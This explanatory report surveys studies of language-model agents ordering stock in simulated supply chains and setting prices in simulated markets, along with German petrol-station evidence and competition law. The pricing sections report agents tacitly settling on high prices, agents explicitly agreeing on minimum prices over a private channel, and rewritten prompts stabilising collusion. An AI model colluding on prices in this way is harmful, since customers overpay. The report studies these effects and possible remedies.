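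Four players each run one company in a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Each week, the factory chooses how many cases of beer to produce, and the other companies choose how many to order from the next company up the chain. The players try to minimize their total combined cost. In Long and colleagues' version, each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case that a company owes its customer costs 1.00. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes another two. The players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

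Customers buy 4 cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Demand changes only once, but orders often swing wildly. Suppose the wholesaler is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so it orders another 10 extra, and it does the same the week after. It ends up with 30 extra cases when it needed 10, because it ignored its supply line, the goods it had ordered but not yet received. Meanwhile, the distributor sees what looks like a lasting jump in demand and orders even more from the factory. Once the beer arrives, everyone has too much and stops ordering.

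### The bullwhip effect

According to *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble called this pattern the bullwhip effect. Parents bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders varied a lot, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

Researchers measure the effect with the bullwhip ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of a company's orders / variance of customer demand

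Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a ratio of 4 means that orders typically swing twice as far as demand.

A company can cause the effect without forgetting its supply line. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a company that follows a sensible rule. Suppose a supermarket chain forecasts weekly demand for frozen raspberries as the average of the last p weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L weeks of forecast demand. L is the delay, so an order placed at the end of week 1 that arrives at the start of week 3 has L = 2. If demand in one week says nothing about demand in the next, the bullwhip ratio is at least

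1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula follows from how the chain calculates its order. It replaces what it sold last week, then adjusts for any change in its forecast. When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out, so the stock target moves by L/p times the difference between them:

order = last week's sales + (L/p) × (last week's sales − sales p weeks earlier)

With L = 2 and p = 5, the order is 1.4 times last week's sales minus 0.4 times the sales five weeks earlier. If the chain normally sells 100 cases a week and sells 110 one week, it orders 114. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders 96. The ratio is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12, which matches the formula's 1 + 0.8 + 0.32.

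If the food processor and its fruit supplier use the same rule, and each forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply. Three such stages increase the variance by a factor of at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, so the last company's orders swing about three times as far as customer demand. The increase can be larger because the formula leaves out changes the companies make to their safety stock as they update their estimates of variability.

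If all three companies forecast from the supermarket's sales instead, the formula uses the sum of their delays. A total delay of 6 gives a ratio of 6.28, so sharing the data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would cut the ratio at each stage to 1.22, but the companies would then respond slowly to a lasting change in demand. Chen and colleagues also list causes other than forecasting, including ordering in large batches and inflating orders when a shortage seems likely.

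### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each role in the Beer Game to a separate agent. Each week, the agent received figures for its company's stock, unfilled orders and incoming order, and replied with a quantity to order. People set the protocol and the objective, and the model had to find a strategy. The researchers compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students, whose teams had an average cost of 3,207 over 20 weeks.

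The agents' average costs in the same game varied widely:

| Model | No help | Budget cap | Shared customer demand | Cap and shared demand | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | – | 3,956 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
| Qwen3-4B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 | 1,236 |

The best result, 652, is 80% below the students' average. The study's text attributes this result to Qwen3-4B, but its cost table lists Qwen2.5 3B. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

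The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage because a few bad games raised the students' average cost. The median student team's cost was 1,735, and the best team's was 696, close to that of the best agents. Long and colleagues left out one team with a cost of 208,920. The best agents' costs were 62% lower than the median team's, while those of GPT-5-mini without help were 23% higher.

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini cut costs by 70%. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, since the small Qwen model beat all the others. Phi-4 and an older DeepSeek model could not play reliably because they broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

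The budget cap limited each agent's total spending, which stopped it from placing huge orders when it ran out of stock. The cap cut costs by 25% to 41% for the first three models but by only 3% for Qwen3-4B, which needed it less.

The researchers added a coordinating agent that saw the whole chain and shared selected information with the other agents but made no decisions. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week helped all four models, as the theory predicts. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o-mini much more, cutting its costs by 69% in total, but more advanced models did worse with the extra information than with the current week's purchases alone. Sharing stock levels and supply lines helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

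The reworded goal was to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of total costs. This cut GPT-4o-mini's costs by 44%. Long and colleagues' figures also show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5-mini and by 70% for Qwen3-4B, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A firm that changes its agent's instructions should test the new wording, even if it seems to mean the same thing.

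### Agent bullwhip

The averages come from repeated games with the same customer demand, prompts and rules. In a 25-week version repeated 30 times, GPT-5-mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. Qwen3-4B averaged 1,585, with a worst game of 2,847. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an order of 8 cases in one game and 12 in another.

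These differences grew along the chain. In a given week, the retailer's orders barely differed between games, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot. The differences also grew over time, because an unusual order changes a company's stock, which changes its later orders. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares orders with demand within a single game, whereas agent bullwhip is about how much orders for the same week vary between identical games. Agent bullwhip remained when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused it.

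In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, small random differences become large ones. An order that is one case too high leads to a correction the following week, so an agent whose choices have a random variance of 1 adds at least 2 to the variance of its orders. If each company also multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by 2.12, as in the raspberry example, the variance is at least 2 for the retailer's orders, 2 × 2.12 + 2 = 6.2 for the wholesaler's, 15.2 for the distributor's and 34.3 for the factory's.

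Long and colleagues found that orders varied just as much when they asked the model for 10 or 100 answers per decision and used the most common one. Taking the median gave similar results. They conclude that the models had no stable rule for managing stock, so asking again just repeated the same poor reasoning.

A vote produces the same order every time only if one answer is clearly the most common. If a model is about equally likely to answer 8 or 12 cases, the most common of even 100 answers can be 8 in one game and 12 in the next. A partly successful vote would also leave a problem upstream, since halving the random variance at every company in the example above would still leave the factory with a variance of at least 17.

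### Training the agents or limiting them

Reinforcement learning worked better. Long and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play groups of complete games against simulated demand. They compared the costs within each group, then adjusted the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely and the others less likely. They trained one model on all four roles. In the test, each company used its own copy, which received only that company's information.

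Training cut the average cost of the 25-week game from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst of 30 games from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%. The test used a different demand pattern from the random demand in training, so the model had not simply memorised the right orders.

When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the agents did worse than untrained agents. Long and colleagues conclude that coordination requires cost information from the whole chain. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because their most successful shared model also scored each order by the later costs of the company that placed it. Learning from all four roles may have mattered more than a common cost target. Either way, four independent companies would have to train a model together or build a realistic simulation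 of each other.

The training succeeded when all four companies used the same trained model, so the test doesn't show how a trained wholesaler would perform if its distributor relied on another company's agent or a person.

A guardrail such as a budget cap does not require this cooperation. In the 25-week game, capping the untrained Qwen3-4B's budget cut the average cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%, and reduced the standard deviation to 12% of the average. Costs were then about as steady as the trained model's, but still higher. The cap helped more than it did in the 20-week game, probably because random differences had more time to build up.

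The researchers set the cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real company would have to estimate demand, and could set the cap too high to prevent panic buying or too low to let the agent respond to a real rise in demand.

### MANGO Arena

In *MANGO Arena*, published in November, Amar (2026) built a similar game around a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Each agent runs its company for its own profit. If a company can't fill an order, it loses the sale. Prices are fixed, an order normally arrives after three periods, and software blocks any order that exceeds a truck's capacity or the company's cash. The agents can also post short public messages.

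Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and two scripted rules. One rule passes on exactly the order it receives, and the other is a textbook formula that orders up to a target based on a forecast. Each played three games of 12 periods with normal supply, with these average bullwhip ratios:

| | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
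| Pass-on rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Textbook formula | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

DeepSeek's orders swung more than the formula's at every company. GPT-6 Luna's amplification hardly grew along the chain in these games, but it did grow in three more games in which a fire stopped the supplier's production.

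Much of the amplification came from ordering in batches. A typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, while customers bought about 12 in every period. The game had no fixed cost per order, such as a delivery fee, that would justify batching. This hurt the companies more than their customers. Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but in five of six comparisons the chain as a whole scored lower than under the scripted rules.

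The rules banned side deals involving money, and Amar's keyword search found no agent proposing one. The agents mostly used the message board to share their stock, orders and forecasts. The lack of detected proposals is mildly reassuring at best, because the agents knew that the game recorded violations, and they had no way to transfer money. Because prices were fixed, the game also could not show whether agents would settle on high prices without discussing them.

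Technical failures distorted Amar's first results. Twenty-two of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of GPT-6 Luna's returned no usable answer, and the game recorded each as an order of zero. These zeros raised the bullwhip ratios and made the models appear to break rules. Some of DeepSeek's calls failed because it used its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning. Amar now counts failed calls separately. A real ordering system also needs to distinguish failed calls from orders of zero, because a supplier may cut production if it receives a zero when the buyer's software has crashed.

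Amar then repeated some games with the same customer demand and settings. When one game with the fire was repeated, the supplier's ratio for GPT-6 Luna rose from 8.0 to 134.2, although neither game had a failed call. The retailer's ratio rose only from 11.0 to 13.6. Small differences near the customer had grown into large ones upstream, as in Long and colleagues' agent bullwhip. In another pair of games, the supplier's ratio fell from 94.2 to 28.0. Three games are too few to say how a fire affects a particular model, but DeepSeek amplified demand more than the formula in both rounds.

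### Four recent models and a typhoon warning

Joo, Cheon and Lee (November 2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested larger and more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all with low reasoning effort. They replaced the distributor with an importer that receives goods from an overseas factory through a port.

On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update changes the chance to 70% or 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer can bring in extra stock before the closure only if it orders on day 11 or 12. The closure would hold back 12 units, so the expected shortage at the first warning is 6 units.

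The best of the simple formulas that Joo and colleagues tried raised the importer's stock target by half of the expected shortage, or 3 units at first, and left the other companies' targets unchanged. It saved an average of 7.8 per game on the ten demand patterns used for the language models. For comparison, a game without a closure cost about 593. The researchers also ran the formula on 1,000 patterns and found a similar saving of 6.3.

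The warning raised the average cost of every language model's chain. Sonnet's chain cost 169.4 more and Opus's 61.9 more, while the increases were smaller for Sol (26.3) and Terra (17.0). Ten patterns are too few to be sure of the increases for Terra and Sol, but the Opus and Sonnet chains cost more with the warning on all ten. The warning didn't reduce any model's average cost even when the port did close.

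Sol, Sonnet and Opus ordered roughly two to three times as much extra stock as a formula that covered the whole expected shortage. The ratio was even higher when the update said the storm was turning away. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although neither bought through the port. This took stock from the importer just before the closure, when it was most needed there. It is sensible for a retailer to want a little extra stock before a storm, but if every company does the same, the chain can end up worse off than if they had all ignored the warning.

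Opus ordered more extra stock than Sonnet but lost much less. Sonnet ordered too late for the goods to arrive in time and kept ordering extra while the port was closed. It also took little account of goods already on their way. Joo and colleagues estimate that Sonnet's agents counted at most 27% of these goods when ordering, compared with 47% to 90% for the other models and 34% for people in a well-known Beer Game experiment from 1989. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet even ordered more when more goods were on their way.

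In normal weather, all four models had bullwhip ratios below 1 at every company, in sharp contrast to the results in MANGO Arena. The newer models may be better at this, but the games also differ. Joo and colleagues told their agents the exact distribution of customer demand, so the agents didn't need to keep updating a forecast, which causes the amplification in Chen and colleagues' formula. Customers in their game also bought from 0 to 8 units a day, while MANGO's bought between about 9 and 15 a period. Because the ratio divides by the variance of demand, the same variation in orders produces a much higher ratio when demand is steady.

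### Whether talking helps

The companies in the typhoon study could not talk to each other, so a wholesaler had no way to learn that its orders were draining the importer. Joo and colleagues cite evidence that agents that negotiate with each other can reduce the bullwhip effect. Negotiating agents can agree on a joint plan, such as keeping the extra stock at the importer, whereas agents that only share their stock levels each decide separately how to use the information. This may explain why MANGO's agents posted so much information on the message board and still ordered in batches, though Amar did not run the game without the board for comparison.

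Consultation may also matter more at some companies than at others. In another simulated Beer Game, Trumpler measured how far agents acted without delegating, consulting or collaborating. Greater autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, but it tended to help companies near the factory and harm those near the customer. If people can check only some of the orders, the retailer's may be a good place to start, since every company further up the chain reacts to them.

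### Good averages and bad games

Agents can have a low average cost across thirty games and still place unstable orders in some of them. This matters because a company goes through only one sequence of orders. Whether the bad games should rule out using an agent depends on what the company would use instead.

The better agents look safe compared with students. In Long and colleagues' comparison, six student teams completed the 25-week game at costs between 1,583 and 14,755. The researchers excluded a seventh team, whose cost was 79,879. Qwen3-4B's worst game cost 2,847, less than the games of four of the six teams. The case for GPT-5-mini is weaker, because its worst game cost more than the games of four of the six.

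The agents look weaker when compared with a formula. In normal weather, the four chains in the typhoon study cost between 4% and 77% more than one that ordered up to a fixed target. All four beat a rule that imitates human players, so they could easily outperform a student team and still be a poor replacement for existing ordering software. A formula also gives the same order for the same figures, so it adds no random variation.

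The formula in the typhoon study had an advantage because researchers had tuned its target to the demand customers would generate. The textbook formula in MANGO Arena had to forecast demand, and it amplified orders up to 41 times when supply was normal. After the fire, it also called for orders larger than a truck could carry.

Unlike an ordinary formula, a language model can read a storm warning. A firm could have a model turn the warning into a probability and an expected length of closure, then let a formula set the orders. Joo and colleagues did not test this combination. Their best formula, which already received the probability as a number, saved only about 1% of the chain's costs, while Sonnet's response to the same warning raised them by about 16%.

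## Pricing agents that arrive at high prices without an agreement

The agents in MANGO Arena proposed no side deals, but they also had no prices to set. Competing sellers that do set prices can settle on mutually profitable ones, far higher than competition would normally allow, without communicating an agreement. This is a form of tacit coordination. Better coordination in a supply chain can benefit every company in it, but here the sellers gain at their customers' expense.

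### When a high price can last

Suppose two companies sell frozen raspberries to the same shops, and each sets a price every week. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a week. If only one charges a low price, it takes most of the customers and earns 16, while the other earns 1. If both charge a low price, each earns 4.

In any single week, a firm earns more by charging the low price, making 16 instead of 10 if its rival charges the high price and 4 instead of 1 if its rival charges the low one. Both firms therefore charge the low price, although each would earn more if both charged the high one.

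The firms may decide differently if they meet every week and remember what happened. Suppose each charges the high price until somebody undercuts, then charges the low price forever. Let C be the weekly profit from cooperating, D the profit from undercutting and N the profit from competing. The firm's patience is d, as in Rubinstein's bargaining model, so a profit that arrives a week later is worth d times as much. Cooperating forever is worth C / (1 − d). Undercutting brings D once and N in every later week, which is worth D + d × N / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

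d ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the example, the threshold is (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5. If one firm's patience is 0.4, cooperating is worth 10 / 0.6 = 16.7 to it and undercutting is worth 16 + 0.4 × 4 / 0.6 = 18.7, so it undercuts. Both firms have to meet the threshold, so cooperation fails even if the other firm's patience is 0.9.

The threat of a price war also depends on the rival noticing the cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that detects undercutting only with probability r:

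d ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + r × (C − N))

If the other processor notices half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it never notices, no firm is patient enough.

The condition shows when a high price can last, but not whether sellers will reach it. Charging the low price every week is also an equilibrium. Executives can form a cartel by meeting and agreeing on the high price, but pricing software would have to reach it through the prices alone.

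### Learning to charge more by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that a simple learning program can do this. Their *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much each price is worth in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the program updates one entry:

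new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit + d × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, a, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Suppose the table lists a value of 100 for undercutting when both prices were high last week. The program undercuts and earns 16, but the best option in the new situation has a value of only 60. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a patience of 0.9, the value of undercutting falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (16 + 0.9 × 60) = 95.5, despite the good week. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, less and less often as it learns.

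Calvano and colleagues had two such programs compete in a simulated market. The products were similar but not identical, so the seller with the higher price kept some customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, which both sellers would charge in a one-period equilibrium, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs had no information about either price or about demand.

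The researchers measured the result with a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The pricing programs mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on an index where 0 means full competition and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist.

The programs might have earned high profits because they had learned to deter price cuts, or just because they had not discovered that undercutting is profitable. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period after learning had finished. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. In most cases the forced cut was unprofitable overall, as it should be if punishment supports the high price.

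The programs took a very long time to learn, however. A program counted as finished only when its preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 periods, or 274 years if prices were set daily. A firm could train the program in a simulation instead, but the firm would need a realistic model of its customers and competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research showing that competitors can easily exploit such programs.

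The two programs were also identical, and other learning programs behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs, not including Q-learning, in every combination. All customers in their market bought from the cheapest seller, which makes the incentive to undercut especially strong. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

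### High prices without threats

The clearest exception in that tournament was a program called UCB playing against a copy of itself. UCB tends to choose prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. The two copies kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Each learned only from its own profits and did not use the rival's price, so neither could have been punishing the other for cutting its price.

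In 2021, Hansen, Misra and Pai described a likely mechanism, in which identical programs can run the same experiments at the same time. If both raspberry processors try the low price in the same weeks, each earns 4 at the low price and 10 at the high one. Neither program records the 16 that a processor could earn by undercutting alone, so both rate the high price as better.

Prices can also rise when neither seller makes this mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, which does about as well over time as the best single fixed price. A second seller then chooses its own pricing policy. The researchers prove that prices end up close to the monopoly level if the second seller makes a reasonable effort to earn money, even if its policy can't react to anything the first seller does. When the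 second seller keeps its prices high, the first seller's best reply is to charge slightly less, which is still a high price. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would not find it in either program.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need 100,000 periods of practice. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. The agents weren't told how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

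Fish and colleagues told both agents to put long-run profit first and tested two versions of the instructions. In the profit prompt, they also told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the volume prompt, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The volume prompt led to an average price of 1.69, while the profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

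When asked, the agents with the profit prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed their focus rather than their knowledge. A shopkeeper who wrote either version would have no reason to suspect that it affected competition. Even GPT-4, when asked whether the wording would lead sellers to collude, answered that it would not.

To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replacement also deleted the agent's other notes, which could account for part of the change, but the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, which suggests that their content mattered.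 Worry about price wars can't fully explain the high prices, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one.

The agents punished price cuts mildly compared with the textbook strategy, under which any cut leads to a permanent price war. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the profit prompt cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and agents with the volume prompt by a fifth of a cent.

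In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt test with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, although the median run was only slightly past halfway. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 and its prices were less extreme, but better reasoning had not removed the problem. The instructions still asked only for profit, so it is debatable whether the agents had acquired a new goal.

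Fish and colleagues deliberately prevented their agents from communicating, but real agents may be able to. Anthropic gave between three and eight profit-maximising agents the same wholesale price and let them compete. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, as an ordinary cartel would. One agent had pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

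Anthropic calls the price matching collusion, but its account doesn't include price levels, and sellers can also match each other at a competitive price. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which could explain some of the matching. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their software project the same name.

Sellers may also coordinate with a platform rather than each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Such strategies could easily exploit the assistants in Magentic Marketplace that favoured the first offer they received.

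### When the sellers differ

Two firms are unlikely to use the same model with the same goal and data. Keppo and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Each pairing played ten games of up to 1,000 periods in the same kind of market.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
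|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

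The prompts set patience at 0.95 for the patient agents and 0 for the short-sighted ones. The two Q-learning rows show the lower of the two final prices because these pairs never settled. The differences in patience and data lowered prices, as the repeated-game condition predicts, but the difference in model size hardly lowered them. The larger and smaller models took more than twice as long to settle, but the larger one then set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so a gap in capability does little to protect customers.

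The short-sighted agent still charged more than the competitive price, although it had no future profit to protect. This doesn't require a threat, because when one seller's price is high, the other's most profitable one-period price is higher too. In one typical game, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted agent charged 1.60. Under the study's demand formula, the most profitable one-period reply to 1.65 is about 1.55.

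Telling an agent to care less about the future may do nothing if the wording is vague. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that had the volume prompt that it is always better to receive profit sooner. The average price was 1.69, the same as without the instruction, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents an exact number and used a different model, so either difference could explain why their instruction worked.

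More sellers generally made high prices harder to sustain. Three patient agents reached 2.00, exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. Four reached 1.63, and five had not settled after 1,000 periods, when the lowest price averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues report 1.51 as only 3% above the competitive price, but they use the two-seller benchmark of 1.47 throughout. Under their demand formula, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so 1.51 is roughly 15% above it.

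The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five games each. Differences between the agents again lowered prices, but from a much higher level. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one brought the average down to 2.00, still above the monopoly price. A price of 2.31 hurts customers but earns each seller only about 7% more than under full competition, because so many customers stop buying.

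### What an agent gets to see

Bichler and colleagues found that the same model can produce high or low prices depending on how a firm connects it to the market. They mostly used Gemini 3 Flash. In one arrangement, the model set a price every period after reading the full recent record, including its rival's prices. In another, it received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and assigned a probability to each possible price. Software drew prices from those probabilities.

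In the market where everyone buys from the cheapest seller, two agents with the full record kept prices so high that customers received 15% of the total gain from trade. With two agents that saw summaries, customers received 95%.

The researchers looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time in a market where products differ. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the record roughly halved the price index, which runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The complete summary setup lowered the index to 0.13. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

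A firm might choose the summary arrangement because it needs far fewer calls to the model and can earn more than a rival's program. Against four standard learning programs, it took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods by undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. A firm can therefore profit from a language model while its customers pay low prices.

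In one run that mixed the two arrangements, prices stayed near the maximum instead of settling in between. The agent with the full record charged the maximum price of 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. The second agent, which returned probabilities every period, charged the same two-thirds of the time and slightly less otherwise, and it earned 66% of the profit. The first agent never retaliated. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". When they hid the first agent's prices from the second, the average market price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The second agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

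These are single runs, as are those with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, so they show what can happen but not how often. With Terra's reasoning switched off, two agents charged the maximum almost all the time and split the profit equally. With reasoning on, customers paid nearly as much, but one agent took 96% of the profit.

### Instructions that improve themselves

People wrote the instructions in all these experiments. Firms increasingly let a model revise an agent's instructions based on its results, and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested what happens when the revisions aim for profit. Two agents priced competing products under the same added instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another model read the records and rewrote the instructions for both agents.

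Prices were above the competitive level from the start. Three rounds of rewriting the agents' instructions did not significantly raise the sellers' total profit, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit came closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The new instructions were for agents to keep a stable discount relative to each other, avoid charging exactly the same price and look for the highest prices buyers would accept. These instructions also worked in markets that were not used in the rewriting.

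Tian forbade the rewriting model to use the instructions as a secret channel between the agents. But the model read both sellers' records and wrote one text for both, which two independent competitors could not do. The experiment is closer to a case where a software supplier uses data from competing clients to improve one pricing product. It doesn't show that separate firms would reach the same result if each improved its own instructions.

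### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second was a penalty that grew the longer an agent charged more than the competitive price. It was subtracted from the agent's profit, and the agents didn't know about it and saw only the reduced profit. The third was an extra seller that charged random prices around 1.47.

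The results below are for the profit prompt, with seven runs each. The index measures where the average price lies on a scale from the competitive price (0) to the monopoly price (1).

| Remedy | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Additional seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The additional seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and Garra calculated the last index from that lower price. The seller's success is partly just the effect of more competition, and a regulator can't easily add a real firm to a market. The penalty is more practical, but Garra could calculate it only because the simulation's demand formula gave the competitive and monopoly prices. A regulator would have to estimate both, and a wrong estimate could lead it to penalize a firm whose costs had risen.

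Instructions are easy to change but have unpredictable effects. Garra's warning left prices above the competitive level in six of the seven runs. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of what it would under normal competition, so no firm would willingly keep the instruction. An authority would also struggle to check whether a firm had kept it.

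Bichler and colleagues suggest testing the whole pricing system against various rivals and with different information, because they conclude that inspecting the model and its prompt is not enough. They also suggest recording the model's inputs, the prices it recommended and when a person overruled it. A firm could do much of this before launch, but it can't test against its competitors' actual agents, and the results above depend heavily on which rival the agent faces.

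### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from pricing software that predates language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used the pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to rivals. But a station might buy the software because its local market is changing, which would affect its margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers used adoption across the station's brand, since head offices often make such decisions for many stations at once.

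An early version of the study, from 2020, reported that margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but not at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents. Keppo and colleagues note that the published version also finds that margins rise only when all local competitors adopt. They suggest that incompatible pricing methods may keep prices down elsewhere.

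The software had no effect on margins at stations without competitors, which suggests that it weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should have helped those stations too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, so the programs may have needed time to learn. But the study can't show what the software was doing, because the researchers inferred who used it, did not have access to its code and could not force a price cut to see whether the rival would retaliate.

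No comparable study of language models exists yet. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have adopted them for pricing too recently to produce enough public data. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace among the companies that have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

### What competition law covers

Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and US courts have held that firms don't break it merely by watching each other and charging similar high prices. Article 101 of the EU treaty applies only to agreements, concerted practices and decisions by associations of firms. Two firms whose agents independently settled on a price of 1.79 would probably not have broken either rule, even if their customers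 overpaid. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents agreed on over a private channel would be much harder to defend.

Authorities don't accept ignorance of the software as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

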